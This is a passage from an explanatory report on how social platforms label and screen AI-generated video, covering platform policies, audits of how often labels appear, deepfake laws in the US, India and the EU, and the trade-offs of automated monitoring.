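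A video that passes any of the first four checks should still go through the others. An AI label doesn't show whether a video is harmful, so platforms should still send a labelled deepfake of an enrolled person to that person.

### What YouTube, TikTok and Meta run

YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to declare realistic content that they made or meaningfully altered with AI. YouTube may also label a video that came from YouTube's own AI tools, contains C2PA metadata or triggers YouTube's internal detection systems. It began labelling photorealistic AI video automatically in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*.

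Creators can usually reverse a label that came from the detection systems, but not one that came from YouTube's tools, C2PA metadata or a manual review. This fits the order above, because it treats a classifier's result as less certain than a signed record. It also leaves creators with no simple way to correct a mistaken record.

YouTube doesn't require a label on every video made or edited with AI. Beauty filters, upscaling, a clone of the creator's own voice and clearly unrealistic scenes, such as a person riding a unicorn, are exempt. A classifier that detected every trace of AI processing would therefore label many exempt videos. YouTube's page gives no error rates for its detection systems.

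TikTok bases its existing labels on declarations, detection models and metadata. It added a private watermark because these labels can disappear when people edit a video elsewhere and upload it again.

Meta said in 2024 that it would use Content Credentials to label AI-made images, but it made no such promise for video, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

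Some platforms also limit how far AI-made posts spread. Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos on its Spotlight feed in August 2026, and LinkedIn introduced classifiers that reduce low-quality AI posts in recommendations, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*. If such a system wrongly flags a post, its creator could lose most of their audience even though the post stays up.

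### How often do labels appear?

Independent audits found that platforms failed to label much of the AI-made content they received, even when it came from well-known generators that mark their output. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran two of these audits using a mix of images and videos.

| Audit | Date | What it tested | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | October 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
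| Indicator | October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator | March 2026 | More than 200 AI-made images and videos | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 (14%) |

In The Washington Post's test, only YouTube labeled the clip, and viewers had to open the description to see the label. All eight platforms removed the credential from the file, so people who downloaded the clip from them could not use the credential to check its origin.

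Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that every platform except Instagram had improved by the March audit. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* traces many of the remaining failures to incompatible formats. OpenAI and Google put their AI statement inside a C2PA record but used different versions of the standard, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. Meta's generator used an older kind of metadata tag, which Instagram and Pinterest read but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't. Better software could fix these incompatibilities without any progress in detection.

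The March audit took place before YouTube's automatic labelling began, so it doesn't measure how well that system works. It also used an easy sample, because the test files came from three large companies and nobody tried to hide their origin.

Audits of posts by ordinary users avoid the second problem. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* drew on posts that fact-checkers had reviewed in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia in October 2025. Only 16.5% of the misinformation containing AI-generated images or video had a visible label. In its 2025 review of search results, AI Forensics found labels on about half of the TikTok posts with AI-generated imagery. Its sample included harmless posts, whose makers have less reason to hide their use of AI.

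Disclosure may be worse in advertising. The detection company Resemble AI examined Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands and flagged 3,379 files, about one in 11, as containing AI media. Only two disclosed it (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). Some of the flags must be wrong. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of real files, about half of the 3,379 would be false alarms, but two disclosures among the remaining 1,700 or so would still be very few.

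### What the law requires

The four laws in the table put their main duties on different companies.

| Law | Main duty | Must a platform screen every upload? | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Platforms remove intimate images after a valid request | No | 48 hours | Enforced since 19 May 2026 |
| India's amended IT rules | Platforms label synthetic media and check uploaders' declarations | Large platforms must, in effect | Labels before publication, two or three hours for some removals | In force since 20 February 2026 |
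| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Generators mark their output and professional users disclose deepfakes | No | Disclosure by the time a viewer first sees the deepfake | In application since August 2026 |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | Companies must not offer AI tools that make intimate images without consent | No | None | In application since 2 December 2026 |

#### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The US law covers both real intimate images and "digital forgeries", its term for deepfakes (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025), so a platform doesn't have to find out whether AI made an image before removing it. The platform must also remove known identical copies within the 48 hours, according to the FTC (2026), which enforces the removal duty. Fingerprint matching is the obvious way to find those copies. The law doesn't require a platform to search for images that nobody has reported.

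Two days is long enough for a person to review most requests, but a platform in doubt still has good reason to remove the video. A platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), while the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. The Act also gives the uploader no formal right to contest a removal.

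#### India's rules

India's Information Technology Amendment Rules of February 2026 require platforms to label synthetic content that looks real, but exempt routine editing. Large social media platforms must also ask uploaders whether a video is synthetic and use technical measures to verify the answer before publication. Because uploaders can lie, the platforms have to check even the videos declared real, which are nearly all of them.

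This comes close to legally requiring a first-line filter, though one that looks for AI-made content rather than harm. The check has to finish within seconds, or the upload has to wait.

The same rules cut the time for obeying a court or government removal order from 36 hours to three. For complaints about intimate images, including AI-made ones, the limit fell from 24 hours to two. A platform can have people review such cases only if staff are available day and night.

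#### The EU's rules

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that make AI generators to mark the output in a form that software can read, and requires people who use the generators professionally to tell viewers that a deepfake is artificial. The 2026 amendment gave makers of generators already on the market a few extra months to add the marks. The article doesn't require people to disclose deepfakes they post as private individuals, or platforms to look for marks.

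If makers comply, more files will arrive with a readable record or watermark, so the checks that need the least computing will become more useful. OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU in October 2026 to comply with the Act.

The "nudification" ban came with the same amendment and also covers tools that make child sexual abuse images. It could reduce how many such fakes are made, but it gives platforms no new way to recognise those made with software from elsewhere.

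The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires platforms to manage systemic risks and be transparent, according to Gazis and colleagues. For the largest platforms, the law lists marking deepfakes as one possible way to reduce those risks.

### Should platforms have to monitor everything?

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act forbids EU governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor what users post. One reason for such limits is that a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of real videos would flag about 14 million a day across YouTube, Meta and TikTok. Critics also worry that a government could later use a deepfake detection system against political speech, and that only the largest companies could afford one.

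Another objection is privacy, because YouTube's likeness detection has to scan the faces of everyone else in new uploads, including children, to find the people who have enrolled. YouTube says it discards those scans immediately and can't use them to identify anyone who hasn't enrolled, but users can't inspect the system to verify this.

Large platforms already scan uploads for copyright and advertising purposes, so supporters of screening can argue that looking for deepfakes gives existing surveillance another purpose more than it adds a new kind. EU law also lets platforms voluntarily search for illegal content without losing their protection from liability for what users post.

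In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that courts could order Facebook to remove copies of a post they had found unlawful, as long as the company didn't have to assess each copy itself. In 2022 it accepted automatic copyright checks on uploads, but only if the systems could adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content. Fingerprint matching fits both rulings fairly well, but a deepfake classifier that blocked videos by itself would fit neither, because it assesses every upload afresh and can't distinguish satire from fraud.

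Using the classifier only to choose videos for a second check answers much of the objection about mistakes, because a false alarm then uses some extra computing but doesn't restrict anyone's speech. It doesn't answer the privacy objection, and it doesn't resolve the problem of mistakes if the flag itself has consequences, as it might under India's rules. Suppose a platform verified ten million declarations a day and labelled every video its detector flagged. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of real videos, the platform would label about 100,000 real videos as synthetic every day.
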